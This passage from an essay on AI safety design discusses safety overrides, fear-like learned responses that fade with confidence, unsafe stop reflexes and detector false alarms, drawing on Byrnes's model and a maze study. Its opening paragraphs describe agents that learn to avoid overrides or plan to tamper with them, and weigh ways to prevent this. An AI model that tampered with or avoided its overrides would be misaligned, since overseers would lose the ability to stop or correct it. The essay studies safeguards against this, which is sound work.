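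The way an agent learns can reduce its incentive to interfere with safety overrides, since some agents ignore overrides when they learn, while others learn to avoid them. Keeping an agent unaware of its overrides is an unreliable safeguard, though, because a capable agent could read about its own design.

Byrnes's picture of interconnected gears suggests a more promising approach. A plan to tamper with the override is a thought, so it has to pass through the same hardwired circuits as any other. If the agent had a strong aversion to tampering, it would drop the idea early instead of using its intelligence to find a method. A drive of this kind could therefore protect a reflex. But the circuits would need to recognize tampering, which again requires a learned detector. Physical measures are cruder but don't need one. Engineers could run the override on separate hardware, use several independent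 sensors, and choose sensors that measure the danger directly instead of a proxy for it.

### Does the response stay strong as the agent grows confident?

Mahajan and colleagues' most successful agent relied less on fear as outcomes stopped surprising it. In the rule they used for the main grid, the influence of fear shrinks by 6% with each step without surprise, so a weight of 0.42 would fall to about 0.02 after 50 such steps.

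This saves time when the agent is right. But suppose a delivery robot has crossed an old bridge safely every day for a year. Each crossing went as the robot expected, so its fear has faded almost to nothing by the day the bridge gives way. This suggests that letting fear fade with certainty leaves an agent unprotected when it is confident but wrong. Mahajan and colleagues did not test this case, and in their mazes the agent met painful squares often enough to learn where they were.

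A learned trigger can also fade because it successfully prevents harm. If a cue predicts harm and the agent always withdraws in time, the harm never comes. In Byrnes's model, whether the prediction then changes depends on the hardwired circuits. When they defer to the prediction, they send it back as the correct answer, so there is no error and the prediction stays the same. When they use their own sensors and detect no harm, the prediction weakens, so a trigger that always worked could gradually stop working.

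The obvious remedy is to keep some responses at full strength whatever the agent has learned. The brainstem makes an unconscious person breathe no matter how many earlier dives went well. But when a response is wrong, it does more harm if it can't fade, as happened in the mazes when fear was both strong and constant. It therefore makes sense to reserve fixed responses for a few irreversible harms and let the others fade. Designers could also set a minimum for the weight, or make the weight depend on how bad the outcome could be as well as on how surprising recent events were.

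### Is stopping always safe?

Some rats froze when they could have escaped a shock by crossing the chamber, and a blacked-out swimmer's first breath underwater can be fatal. A hardwired stop response in a machine can be just as dangerous. A robot that freezes while carrying a patient downstairs may drop the patient, and a program that halts partway through moving a hospital's records may leave doctors unable to read them.

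Strict guardrails can also leave a planner with no permitted plan. If a car is going too fast to avoid both a cyclist and a wall, for example, every plan may break some rule. If breaking a guardrail only carries a penalty, the planner can choose the least harmful plan, but a sufficiently important task can then outweigh a guardrail. Designers might rank the guardrails so that the agent gives up the less important ones first and never trades any of them for progress on its task.

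False alarms matter too. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of dangerous plans and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Out of a million plans, it would stop 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones. If every stop were disruptive, the operators would be under pressure to make the detector less sensitive.

Many AI systems, however, can stop safely. An AGI that proposes experiments or writes software can usually pause for an hour without hurting anyone. Where a sudden halt would be dangerous, the override can trigger something else, such as pulling over, setting down the load or passing control to a simpler program that only has to finish safely. Similarly, a rat may freeze at one threat and flee from another. Engineers would have to work out the right response for each situation in advance, which is feasible for a delivery robot but much harder for an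 agent that can take on almost any job.
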